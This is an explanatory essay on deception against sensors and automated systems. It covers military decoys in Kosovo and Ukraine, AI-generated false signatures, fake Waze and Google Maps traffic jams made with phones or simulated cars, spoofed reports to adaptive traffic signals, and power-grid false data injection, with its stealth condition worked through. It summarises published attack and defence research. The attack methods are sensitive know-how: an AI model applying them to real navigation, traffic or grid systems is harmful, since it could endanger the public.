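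| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 | Reported effects of strikes |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 | Its own statement |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 | Pilot's report plus a second source |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 | Draft report of the search on the ground |

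NATO's own search figure was 26 wrecked tanks and self-propelled guns. *Newsweek*'s 14 may cover tanks alone.

In the official figures, decoys explain little of the gap. The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* gives the results of NATO's review of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The assessors found 26 wrecks and accepted 67 more strikes on other evidence. They set aside 19 reports as duplicates, could not confirm 60, and identified 9 targets as decoys. Decoys made up 5 per cent of the reports, or 10 per cent of the 88 that NATO did not count. *True Blue* gives 25 decoys in 1,102 validated strikes on targets of all kinds.

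However, the two-source rule was poorly suited to finding decoys, because it required only that the aircraft had attacked what appeared to be a valid target. A convincing dummy looks like a tank both in cockpit video and to a forward air controller, so the two sources can agree and both be wrong. An inspector on the ground could tell the difference, but the 67 accepted strikes had left no wreck to inspect. An unknown number of them may have hit dummies.

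Witnesses describe decoys as common. A NATO pilot, writing for NDU Press (2019), recalled that they multiplied as the war went on. A source in the NATO-led force that entered Kosovo told The Times (1999) that troops had found three damaged tanks and "a huge number of dummy tanks and artillery". The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* described a 400-mile tour of heavily bombed areas that turned up little damaged equipment. But dummies still recognisable in June had probably not taken a direct hit, so their number is better evidence of how many the Yugoslavs built than of how many bombs they drew.

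NATO said the wrecks were missing because the Yugoslavs had taken them away. *True Blue* points out that the Yugoslavs used about a hundred heavy transporters during the withdrawal, and that the search began only in early July. *Disjointed War* argues that they are unlikely to have removed many wrecks, because they had few such vehicles, faced constant air attack and had little reason to risk lives for scrap. The bombing stopped on 10 June, so air attack would not have been a danger after that. However, the search team found no drag marks, although NATO officials had cited marks left by dragged tanks as evidence.

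Counting the vehicles that left Kosovo could have settled much of this, but nobody did. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations show nine fewer tanks and one fewer self-propelled gun at the start of 2000 than a year earlier. That drop of ten is smaller than the 26 wrecks NATO examined, so the declarations can't be a full record of the damage. Yugoslavia may have understated its losses, or some wrecks may have been vehicles already out of service, which reporters said the army had used as decoys.

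RAND's conclusion that NATO destroyed few heavy weapons seems the better supported. RAND attributes this mainly to cloud, forests, villages, high-flying aircraft and strict rules about identifying targets. The Yugoslav army probably protected itself more by hiding real tanks than by building fake ones.

### Rocket launchers and drones in Ukraine

Since August 2022, Ukraine has used wooden copies of HIMARS, a US truck-mounted rocket launcher, to draw Russian missiles. The copies make good decoys because real launchers are few, valuable and quick to move. A Russian commander who spots an apparent launcher has little time to check whether it is real, since a real one could soon drive away.

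Russia mixes Shahed long-range attack drones with cheaper Gerbera and Parodiya decoys that air defences can mistake for Shaheds. Owl Insight counted 6,421 Russian drones in November 2026, of which Ukraine downed about 82 per cent (*Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, 2026).

Ukraine's published totals do not give the share of decoys. The air force's report for the night before 1 November combines all three types in a single figure (NV, 2026, *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered*). If only Shaheds have jet engines, the number of jets sets an upper limit on the number of decoys. About 44 per cent of November's drones were jet-powered, so at most 56 per cent were decoys. In a later attack, 52 of 77 drones had jet engines (Vivdych, 2026, *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*), so at most 25, or about a third, were decoys. The real shares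 are probably well below these limits, since many propeller-driven drones are armed Shaheds.

The totals also don't show how crews tell decoys from armed drones. Speed should help, because a slow propeller drone can't pass for a jet. If it does, Russia's existing decoys are less useful as cover for its jet drones, though they can still hide the slower Shaheds.

Rushton (2026) reports in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* that Ukraine's military intelligence agency has described a new version of the Gerbera, the Gerbera-2, with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres. Recognising a drone as a Gerbera may therefore no longer be enough, because a crew must also work out which version it is.

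Telling decoys from armed drones matters more when interceptors are expensive. Suppose an armed drone would do $1 million of damage. Firing a $10,000 interceptor makes sense if the chance that the drone is armed exceeds 1 per cent, so the crew might as well shoot at everything. Firing a $500,000 missile makes sense only if the chance exceeds 50 per cent, so the crew needs to identify decoys first. Identifying them also matters when interceptors are running out, whatever they cost.

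Decoys can also inflate the defender's interception rate. If 40 of 100 drones are decoys and the defenders stop 38 decoys and 44 armed drones, their overall rate is 82 per cent, but their rate against armed drones is only 73 per cent. Actual rates do differ by drone type. In one week of late November, Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of jet Shaheds and neutralised 91 per cent of other drones, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

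### Whether sensors make the battlefield transparent

Around 2000, the US admiral Bill Owens predicted that commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, has described something close to this near the front. *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), by Michael Posey and Chase Metcalf of the US Army War College, quotes him as saying that "absolute transparency" has created a zone of "absolute death" 10 to 15 kilometres deep. The lack of large advances in Ukraine fits his account. Cheap drones are also particularly good at exposing dummies, because they can fly low, look from several sides and return an hour later to see whether anything has moved.

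Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that AI will help the hider more than the finder, because the hider knows its own forces and can model them in detail, while the finder must work from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. The hider can then train a *generative adversarial network*, in which one program produces fakes, another is trained to detect them, and each improves in response to the other. Such networks have produced photographs of people who do not exist, and Geist and Blumenthal think they could also produce false sensor signatures of military targets.

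They also expect fakes to be hard to detect, because a detector must learn from genuine examples. A deceiver can add traces typical of fakes to its real radio traffic, so that real and fake traffic look alike. Combining data from many sensors may not help, because tracking many targets this way requires approximations that sometimes give wrong answers, and a deceiver could search for those cases. Geist and Blumenthal call an automated planner of such deceptions a "fog of war machine".

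Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, distinguish misleading deceptions, which make one wrong answer attractive, from ambiguity-increasing ones, which leave the target unsure. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that AI could increase ambiguity by arranging decoys, false signals and real equipment into scenes that make no sense to people or machines. An enemy might then wait for better information or spread its forces thinly.

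The argument is stronger for signals than for solid objects. A generator learns to fool the hider's own detector, but the enemy's detector may rely on different features. A false signature must also come from a physical object in a field, where a drone can fly up to it. Geist and Blumenthal themselves note that commanders have often avoided deception because it takes resources from the fighting, and that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than none.

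Posey and Metcalf counter the case for transparency with examples of surprise. In 1991, Iraqi observers saw fuel convoys, bridging equipment and new camps west of Kuwait, but their leaders dismissed these as exercises or routine movements because they expected an attack from the south and the sea. In August 2024, Ukraine surprised Russia by invading the Kursk region. It had told few officers, moved units under the pretence of training and disrupted Russian surveillance. Singer (2025), in *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn’t Ready*, adds Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with drones hidden in lorry trailers.

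These cases show that surprise is still possible, but not that AI made it possible. Kursk and Spiderweb also relied mostly on concealment. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes a closer example of a manufactured circumstance. Before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines and played recorded voices to make it seem that soldiers were there. Ground robots then attacked elsewhere and took a section of trench. The robots were also new to the defenders, so it is hard to know how much the voices contributed.

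The two sides are partly talking about different things. Zaluzhny's remark concerns vehicles within a few kilometres of the front, where a drone can check almost anything. The examples of surprise concern plans, which cameras can't record, so an army may still be able to hide why its lorries are moving even if it can't hide the lorries.

### Chinese training against military AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, treats enemy AI as something to attack. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue side used AI-assisted targeting to attack the Red side's artillery and seemed to destroy it. The controllers then stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had lost more than half its own artillery. Red had set out decoy guns and what its commander called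 "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue had revealed the positions of its own guns by firing at them.

The story comes from the winning commander's explanation, so it is better evidence of what the PLA practises than of how well that would work in a war. But it shows why a decoy is worth more than the price of the shell wasted on it.

PLA writers call the wider idea "counter-AI warfare" and divide it into attacks on an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include changing how a vehicle appears to radar, cameras and heat sensors, and imitating another vehicle's engine vibration. Chinese companies advertise products for this, including an inflatable radar vehicle with moving parts.

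The PLA also trains its own people to avoid being deceived. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills for pilots to tell apart. In April 2025, the military newspaper *PLA Daily* warned commanders against depending too much on technology and recommended war games in which officers practise overruling bad advice from machines. Meanwhile, China is buying better sensors. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found many small orders with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments rather than large-scale deployment.

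### Treating deception as a hypothesis

Warning people about deception does not protect them well. In the 1980 collection, the intelligence scholar Richards Heuer argued that people who suspect a trick still tend to favour their first explanation. He later developed *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a procedure meant to counter this. The analyst lists several explanations and all the important evidence in a grid, judges how likely each explanation is, and finds the few pieces of evidence on which the conclusion depends. The analyst then reports the result and names future observations that would change it.

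In *Midway Revisited*, a paper from the US research organisation MITRE, Stech and Elsässer (2004) argue that this procedure lets analysts forget how often the same evidence appears when a hypothesis is false, because they estimate how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence. In Stech and Elsässer's version, analysts include deception among the hypotheses and estimate the probability of the evidence both if a hypothesis is true and if it is false.

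Their small example is krypton gas detected in a country that might have a nuclear weapons programme. They call krypton a by-product of uranium enrichment, but it comes mainly from reprocessing spent reactor fuel. This error doesn't affect their reasoning. Engineers also use the gas to find leaks in pipelines, and a government might release it deliberately to frighten its neighbours.

A hypothetical example shows how much the deliberate release matters. Of 1,000 such countries, 100 have a programme, 50 are bluffing and 850 are doing neither. Analysts would detect krypton in 90 per cent of the countries with programmes, all of the bluffers and 30 per cent of the rest. They would also find suspicious purchases of equipment in 80 per cent of the first two groups but only 5 per cent of the third. Both signs would appear in 72 countries with programmes, 40 bluffers and about 13 of the rest, so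 a country showing both would have about a 58 per cent chance of having a real programme. An analyst who counted the 50 bluffers as innocent would put that chance at about 84 per cent.

Stech and Elsässer applied their method to the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when US aircraft carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet. They gave the ambush a starting probability of 9 per cent, then added the evidence available to the Japanese navy. Radio traffic placed the American carriers in the South Pacific, for instance, but nobody had seen them there after 17 May, and they had no obvious purpose there. The estimated probability rose to 70 per cent in May and 98 per cent by 3 June.

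Those numbers rely heavily on hindsight, because Stech and Elsässer already knew which evidence had mattered when they chose the probabilities. A simple tally under Heuer's original method gave 10 items for an ambush and 7 against, compared with 9 for and 9 against the Japanese navy's preferred explanation. That would have justified doubting the plan, but hardly being near certain of an ambush. Their advice on testing is more useful, because a Japanese feint towards New Guinea or Australia might have revealed that the carriers had left.

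They also distinguish a *local* fault, such as a broken sensor or a lying agent, from a *global* deception that an enemy coordinates. Local faults rarely form a pattern across sources. A global deception should be consistent across them, but the truth is too.

An analyst still has to think of the possible deception. Courand thought that software could not detect deception automatically, but could help the analyst build a deception scenario and test it. In his example, satellite observations show that a Soviet submarine needs 8 to 13 units of time for maintenance. The analyst asks whether the crew could service two submarines in that time, using a heat decoy to make the second look like the first. The timetable works only if tugs tow the submarines in and out of the bay, so the analyst can test the idea by checking whether the water is deep enough and whether any sensor should have detected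 the towing.

### Who answers for a diverted strike

A successful decoy draws enemy fire to the wrong place, where there may be civilians. In *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, considers whether the deceiver is responsible if they are harmed. Corn notes that the law generally permits military deception. The problem is older than AI. On D-Day in 1944, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches.

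One possible test of responsibility is control. Under Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a guide to the law of armed conflict, a person who takes control of an enemy weapon becomes responsible for its use, depending on how much control they have and for how long. Someone who takes over a missile's guidance and steers the missile into a hospital is clearly responsible, but putting up a plywood launcher does not involve taking control of a weapon, because the enemy still chooses whether to fire.

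Corn thinks it is much harder to argue that corrupting an enemy's decisions amounts to control. Treating it as control could also excuse attackers from their own duty to take precautions, since they could blame the deceiver for their mistakes. But the manual suggests that responsibility may also arise when harm to civilians is foreseeable. On that reasoning, a dummy launcher next to an occupied block of flats is harder to justify than an equally convincing one in an empty field.

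The law remains unsettled, especially for automated systems that choose where false targets appear. Corn also asks what attackers must do to check the data their targeting systems use, now that they know enemies try to corrupt it. An army that expects decoys has more reason to verify a target before firing, and to use something besides a second camera pointed at the same object.

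## False traffic jams on navigation maps

In early February 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert released a video of himself pulling a small red handcart through empty streets. The cart held 99 smartphones running Google Maps, and the map showed the streets behind him in red, its colour for heavy traffic. One of the streets ran past Google's Berlin offices. In *Google Maps Hacks*, the text that accompanies the work, Ahlert (2020) says that marking the street red diverted cars to other routes, but gives no figures.

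Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where the map showed a huge jam although there was hardly a car nearby. According to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), he spent more than a year gathering phones for a single day. He rented some and borrowed others from friends, along with their SIM cards and Google accounts. He kept the date of the performance secret in case Google took action against the accounts. Other people have since repeated the trick, once with only 20 phones.

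### From slow phones to slow cars

According to Google's documentation, the service calculates traffic speed mainly from anonymised phone locations. It combines these with the usual speeds for that road and hour, data from partners such as local transport departments, and users' reports of crashes or roadworks. When there are few phones on a road, the service relies more on the usual speeds.

Every phone in the cart correctly reported its position as it moved along the street at walking pace, so this was a staged scene. The error was in inferring slow cars from slow phones. The May Day crowd had caused the same error without trying to deceive anyone.

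9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* reports that Weckert told a German newspaper the map did not react when the cart stood still, and that he often had to pull it up and down the same street. He also said that when another vehicle using Google Maps drove past, the street went back to normal on the map.

If that is right, the service does more than count phones. One fast phone is better evidence of traffic conditions than many slow ones, because a slow phone may belong to a pedestrian or someone looking for parking, while a car can't cross a traffic jam at full speed. A motorcycle sometimes can, by riding between lines of cars, so it helps to know which phones are on motorcycles. Google told 9to5Google that its maps could already tell motorcycles from cars in some countries, including India, but that it had not "quite cracked traveling by wagon".

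Weckert's phones were also too close together to resemble a real traffic jam. At about 6.5 metres each, 99 queuing cars would fill some 640 metres of a lane, but his phones fitted into one cart. Close clusters can be genuine, since bus passengers also carry dozens of phones in one place. A service could count any such cluster as a single vehicle, which would reduce the cart to one slow car. On a street with no other phones, that may still be enough to make the map show a jam.

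### Simulated cars in Waze

Software can imitate phones without anyone going near the road. Two groups of researchers tried this on Waze, a navigation app that Google bought in 2013. Unlike Weckert's phones, their simulated cars sent false reports, because no phones were on the road.

The first group, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, placed simulated Waze drivers on the campus roads of the Technion, a university in Haifa, Israel (*Exploiting Social Navigation*, 2015). Parked drivers produced no jam, probably because many real users open the app before setting off. Slow drivers failed too, because campus traffic is always slow and Waze measured congestion against earlier speeds. The researchers therefore had the simulated cars drive fast for a while, to raise the road's apparent normal speed, and then slow down.

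Fifteen simulated cars were enough to create a false traffic jam on Waze. The jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the simulation stopped, and Waze recommended a four-minute route in place of a three-minute one. The Jerusalem Post's *Technion students find way to hack Waze, create fake traffic jams* reported that a jam lasted for hours and diverted motorists. The research paper shows only the changed recommendation and describes the diversion of real drivers as a possibility.

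In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) tested simulated cars on Waze in five US states and British Columbia. A single slow simulated car on an empty road always made Waze show a traffic jam. The researchers chose remote roads in the middle of the night and stopped the tests whenever a real Waze user came near.

They also wanted to know what would happen if real drivers were passing at normal speed. They sent fast and slow simulated cars past the same spot and worked out a formula that matched the speed Waze displayed. With M cars in the larger group, m in the smaller, and an average speed over all the cars:

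- displayed speed = (M × speed of larger group + m × average speed) / (M + m)

The formula gives extra weight to the majority of cars. This works well against accidental outliers, such as a driver who stops for petrol, but it makes the error larger than a plain average would once an adversary controls the majority. If three real cars pass at 60 mph and two fake ones at 10, the plain average is 40 mph and the formula gives 52. With two real cars and three fakes, the average is 30 mph and the formula gives 18.

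Creating that majority took little computing power. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated cars on one server, using 2 per cent of its processor, and the resulting jam lasted throughout an hour-long test.

Checking a second map would not always have exposed a fake. Google Maps did not copy the false congestion, but it displayed fake accidents and roadworks from Waze about two minutes later without verifying them, so a single Waze report could put the same fake accident on both maps.

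### Proof that phones have met

In a *Sybil attack*, one adversary poses as many participants. Counting sources fails against this attack because the adversary controls how many identities to run. A thousand accounts run by one person on a single server are no better evidence of a jam than that person's word, whereas independent reports from a thousand drivers would be overwhelming evidence.

Wang and colleagues proposed checking that devices had been physically near each other. The Waze server would pick two phones that reported nearby locations and send one a random string to broadcast over Wi-Fi. The other phone would have to send the string back to the server, which it could do only if it was within range of the broadcast. In tests between cars on a highway, this worked 98 per cent of the time at distances under 80 metres and less than 10 per cent of the time beyond 140 metres.

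Each successful test links two devices, and over time the links form a network. An attacker can link simulated phones to one another at will, but can link them to strangers' phones only by driving around with a real phone. An algorithm takes short random walks through the network, starting from places known to be genuine, such as a hotel's public Wi-Fi. Few walks cross into the cluster of fakes, so a device is suspect if the walks seldom reach it relative to the number of links it has.

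Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 fakes. When all the fakes depended on one real phone, the algorithm ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine user over 98 per cent of the time. To lower that to 50 per cent, the attacker needed at least 500 real phones. The simulation used a statistical model to generate meetings between users, rather than Waze's records, so the figures for a real city could differ.

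The method was weaker against small groups, though with 20 fakes the ranking was still right about 90 per cent of the time. This weakness matters because an attacker needs only a small group on a quiet road.

Weckert's handcart would probably have passed the test. The phones were within Wi-Fi range of one another and of any passing car. The owners of the borrowed phones had also carried them around the city, so those phones would already have had links to genuine users. The main defence that Ben Sinai and colleagues proposed, comparing a phone's reported position with the mobile mast it is using, would not have caught the cart either. Both checks can confirm that a phone exists and that its reported position is roughly right, but not that it is in a car or that 99 phones belong to 99 different drivers.

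They would still make deception much harder. One server can put simulated cars on any road in the world, while Weckert prepared for a year to affect a few streets for a day.

Another approach is to look for vehicles whose movements are too similar. Khan, Utsho and Jahan (2026), in *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, compare the GPS tracks of vehicles that exchange radio messages and group those that nearly coincide. They report detecting 99 per cent of fakes where traffic is sparse. This test should flag phones in a cart, but cars in a real jam also follow the same line at the same speed, and Khan and colleagues note that overlapping tracks caused many false alarms in earlier systems. A forger can also copy real movements. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) includes an attack in which a vehicle rebroadcasts its neighbours' messages under invented identities.

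### One false message at a traffic signal

Some newer traffic signals adjust their timing using the position and speed that cars broadcast. One such system, I-SIG, sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, reduced total delay by 26.6 per cent in tests at intersections in Arizona and California. Digital certificates are meant to ensure that each message comes from a registered vehicle, so that an attacker cannot invent large numbers of cars.

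In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) examined what one car with a valid certificate, even one parked at a nearby petrol station, could do by misreporting its position and speed. They ran the signal control system, I-SIG, on 873 snapshots of simulated traffic, typically of about 100 vehicles, and tried every false report that might affect signal timing. The most damaging reports increased total delay by 68.1 per cent on average, making traffic worse than it would have been without I-SIG.

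The program was vulnerable because it planned only two stages by default. This gave each stream of traffic one green light, and the program tried to serve every approaching vehicle within that plan. If the attacker claimed to be a car that would arrive very late, the program held the light green for it while everyone else waited. With five stages, the program could serve the late car during a second green light, and the extra delay fell to 11.5 per cent.

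The developers had a reasonable case for planning only two stages. The roadside computer has to finish its plan within a few seconds, and planning three stages took it more than three seconds. Chen and colleagues found that, without an attack, planning two stages instead of three added only 6.5 per cent to the delay, so ordinary testing gave little reason to worry about it.

A faster computer would not solve the problem, because most cars do not yet broadcast anything. Until 95 per cent of them do, which could take 25 to 30 years, I-SIG has to estimate where the others are. It finds the farthest stopped car that is broadcasting in a lane and assumes that a queue fills the space between that car and the junction, at 6.56 metres per vehicle. A single false report of a car stopped 300 metres back in an empty lane therefore makes I-SIG register a queue of about 45 cars. Certificates do not prevent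 this, because the attacker uses one genuine identity and I-SIG adds the other cars itself.

Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on an hour of filmed traffic at a real intersection. With half the cars equipped and five-stage planning, repeated false reports raised the total delay by 193 per cent. Cars waiting to turn left overflowed their lane and blocked the road behind them. On one approach, about 22 per cent of the vehicles arriving during the jam took over seven minutes to make a half-minute trip. The longer, five-stage plan made this worse because the program could keep postponing the same cars.

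The attacker in that study knew how I-SIG worked. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who did not know and had to train a model to imitate it. Even the imitation may be unnecessary. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) simulated an intersection in Cologne where a program had learned by trial and error which light to turn green. The average wait was about 5 seconds without an attack and about 17 seconds when an attacker always reported the longest plausible queue on one approach. An attacker who knew the program's inner workings, but could only exaggerate the same queue, did no better, so keeping the algorithm secret would offer little protection.

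### Checking reports against the road

A camera over Weckert's street would have shown that there were no cars on it. Chen and colleagues recommended the same kind of check for traffic signals, using sensors the attacker does not control, such as the vehicle detectors already buried at many stop lines.

Cameras at a junction cover only about 100 metres, but radio messages from cars travel 300 or more, so an attacker can claim to be just out of view. In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues present a detector that works outwards from the cars that the sensors can confirm, using a model of how drivers follow one another to predict where the next car should be. If a car's message differs greatly from the prediction, the detector treats the car as suspect and reruns the signal plan without it to measure its effect. In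 simulation, the detector caught at least 95 per cent of attacks, with a false-positive rate of no more than 7 per cent.

Navigation maps cover far more road than cameras do, so false traffic reports must often be detected from the reports alone. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) models this as a game between an attacker, who exaggerates travel times by amounts that could pass for normal variation, and a defender, who decides when to raise an alarm and is penalized for each false one. Detection is difficult partly because a fake jam soon causes real ones as diverted drivers crowd onto other roads, and much of the unusual traffic on the map is then genuine. A detector trained against an attacker that adapted to it performed better than the simpler detectors tested.

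Eghtesad and colleagues suggest that after an alarm, the service could ignore untrusted phones and fall back on historical averages and trusted roadside sensors. But a real crash on a road without sensors would then disappear from the map too. Wang and colleagues saw the same danger in discarding all inconsistent reports. An attacker who wanted only to disable the service could do so by sending obvious nonsense to trigger the defence.

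## False measurements in a power grid

Power grid operators can check their readings against each other because physical laws link them, whereas a navigation service often has only the phones' own reports of what is happening on a street. The power entering a junction must equal the power leaving it, so a false reading on one line should conflict with the readings around it. Operators had long used such conflicts to find faulty meters. In 2009, three computer scientists showed that an attacker who knows the network can falsify several meters together without causing any conflict.

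### Estimating the state of a grid

A transmission grid consists of junctions called *buses*, where generators and customers connect, and the lines between them. Meters measure the power entering at each bus and flowing along each line, and send the readings to a control centre. Because the readings contain small errors, a program called a *state estimator* combines all the readings to estimate the condition of the grid. Staff use this estimate to check what would happen if a line or generator failed, and adjust the generators if necessary.

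That condition, or *state*, consists mainly of the voltage angle at each bus, which describes how far the bus's alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. In a simplified model that engineers often use, the power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. Every reading is then a weighted sum of the unknown angles, plus an error:

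- z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of n unknowns, z the list of m readings, and e the list of meter errors. H is a table of weights that depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. Because there are more meters than unknowns, usually no x fits every reading exactly. The estimator chooses the x̂ that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible, counting accurate meters more heavily through a second table of weights, W:

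- x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The program then calculates the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components. It raises an alarm if this exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution, as with the gate of a Kalman filter.

Suppose a grid has two unknowns, x1 and x2, and three equally accurate meters that read x1, x2 and x1 − x2. If the true values are 5 and 3, perfect meters read 5, 3 and 2. If an attacker raises the first reading to 6, the readings conflict, because 6 − 3 is not 2. The estimator spreads the discrepancy evenly, putting x1 at 5.67 and x2 at 3.33, so each reading differs by about 0.33 from the value these estimates imply. The size of the residual is about 0.58. If the meters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate has a threshold of about 0.26, so the alarm sounds.

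If the attacker also raises the third reading, the meters show 6, 3 and 3. These fit x1 = 6 and x2 = 3 exactly, so the residual is zero, as it was for the true readings, but the estimate of x1 is wrong by 1.

### Why the residual does not change

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same trick works in any grid that fits this model. The attacker decides on an error c to introduce into the estimate, and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimator receives z + Hc instead of z:

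- new estimate = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c
- new residual = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

In the first line, multiplying Hc by (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW gives c. In the second, Hc cancels out. The estimate therefore moves by exactly c, however large c is, while the residual stays the same. In the three-meter example, c is (1, 0) and Hc is (1, 0, 1), so the attacker had to add 1 to the first and third readings.

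The false readings are exactly what the meters would show, with the same random errors, if the state were x + c. The attacker makes them consistent by calculation, whereas the readings from a staged scene are consistent because real objects produce them all.

Power engineers already had methods for dealing with several bad readings that support one another. But Liu and colleagues pointed out that these methods used the same residual test to detect whether anything was wrong, so if the test raised no alarm, the search for bad readings never began.

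In the journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) also considered an attacker who controls too few meters to keep the residual unchanged. Such an attacker can still use the margin the threshold allows for ordinary errors. In the example, raising only the first reading by 0.44 would shift the estimate of x1 by about 0.29 and leave the residual just under the threshold, if the other readings were exact.

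### How much access and knowledge the attacker needs

Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. The largest has 1,122 meters.

| Attacker's aim in the 300-bus grid | Meters needed |
|---|---|
| Any error in the estimate, using the most convenient meters | 4 |
| A chosen error in one chosen variable, with the others unchanged | About 10 in a typical case, always under 40 |
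| Chosen errors in ten chosen variables, with the others unchanged | 55 to 140 |
| Any error in the estimate, using randomly selected meters | About 340 for a 60 per cent chance |

Four meters were enough in every test grid, because H is mostly zeros. Each bus connects to only a few others, so a change in its angle affects only nearby meters. An attacker who can choose which meters to falsify can exploit this, but one who must use whatever meters are accessible needs far more.

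An attacker who controls more than m − n meters is certain to succeed. Each meter the attacker does not control adds one condition, that c must not change its reading. If there are fewer than n such meters, c has more unknowns than conditions, so some nonzero c satisfies them all. In the three-meter example, any two meters are enough. In the 300-bus grid, which has 299 unknowns, the attacker needs 824 meters, or 73 per cent, to be certain of success.

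The attacker also needs to know the current H. Power companies keep H in their control centres, and it changes whenever maintenance or a breakdown takes equipment out of service. Suppose such a change makes the third meter in the example read twice the difference between x1 and x2, while the true values stay at 5 and 3. The correct readings are now 5, 3 and 4. An attacker who still adds 1 to the first and third readings produces 6, 3 and 5, but a grid with x1 = 6 and x2 = 3 would give 6 on the third meter. The residual is 0.33, which is enough to set off the alarm.

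The simplified model is also less accurate for large grids. In the full model, the readings depend nonlinearly on the state, so the false data needed to produce a given error depend on the current state as well as on H. The attacker must therefore estimate the real state first. Liu and colleagues acknowledged these difficulties, and in 2011 they added that experienced operators might notice something odd in the results even when they passed the residual test.

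### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

An operator who detects false data still needs to know the true state. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when a system can recover that state exactly. They assumed that uncorrupted sensors have no noise, that the attacker can change the readings of corrupted sensors by any amount, and that the defender does not know which sensors are corrupted.

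A program is guaranteed to recover the true state despite any q corrupted sensors only if every two possible states would give different readings on more than 2q sensors. If states A and B would give different readings on only four sensors, an attacker who controls two of those four can make them show the values for B when A is true. Two of the readings then match A and two match B. The readings would be identical if B were true and the attacker had corrupted the other two sensors, so no program could tell from them which state is real.

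A difference cannot show up in more sensors than there are, so no method can guarantee exact recovery once half the sensors are corrupted. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) gives the condition for one recovery method simply as fewer than half the sensors being corrupted. Fawzi and colleagues showed that almost all systems can tolerate any number of corrupted sensors below half, in the mathematical sense that a system with randomly chosen numbers would almost certainly do so. Tolerating that many also takes readings over several time steps, so that a difference that shows up in only a few sensors at first has time to affect others.

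A power grid estimated from a single set of readings has neither advantage. In the three-meter example, the readings 6, 3 and 2 cannot all be correct. The true state could be (5, 3) with the first meter false, (6, 4) with the second false, or (6, 3) with the third false. The operator cannot tell which, even though fewer than half the meters are corrupted. In the 300-bus grid, some pairs of states differ in only 4 of the 1,122 meter readings. By the same rule, falsifying two of those four can leave the true state in doubt, though it would normally set off the alarm. Falsifying all four can avoid the alarm.

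Even when recovery is possible in principle, it can take too much computation. The ideal method is to find the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the readings, but the number of sets to try grows very quickly with the number of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues proposed minimising the sum of the sizes of the residuals (the differences between the readings and the estimate) rather than the sum of their squares. A computer can do this efficiently. If three meters measure the same quantity and read 5, 5 and 9, least squares gives 6.33, while the sum of sizes is smallest at 5, so the false reading has no influence. This quicker method sometimes tolerates fewer corrupted sensors than the ideal one.

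Much of the later work uses the same assumptions. For example, *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) assumes that the attacker controls an unknown but fixed set of sensors and that the defender knows the maximum size of that set, though that maximum would be hard to know in practice.

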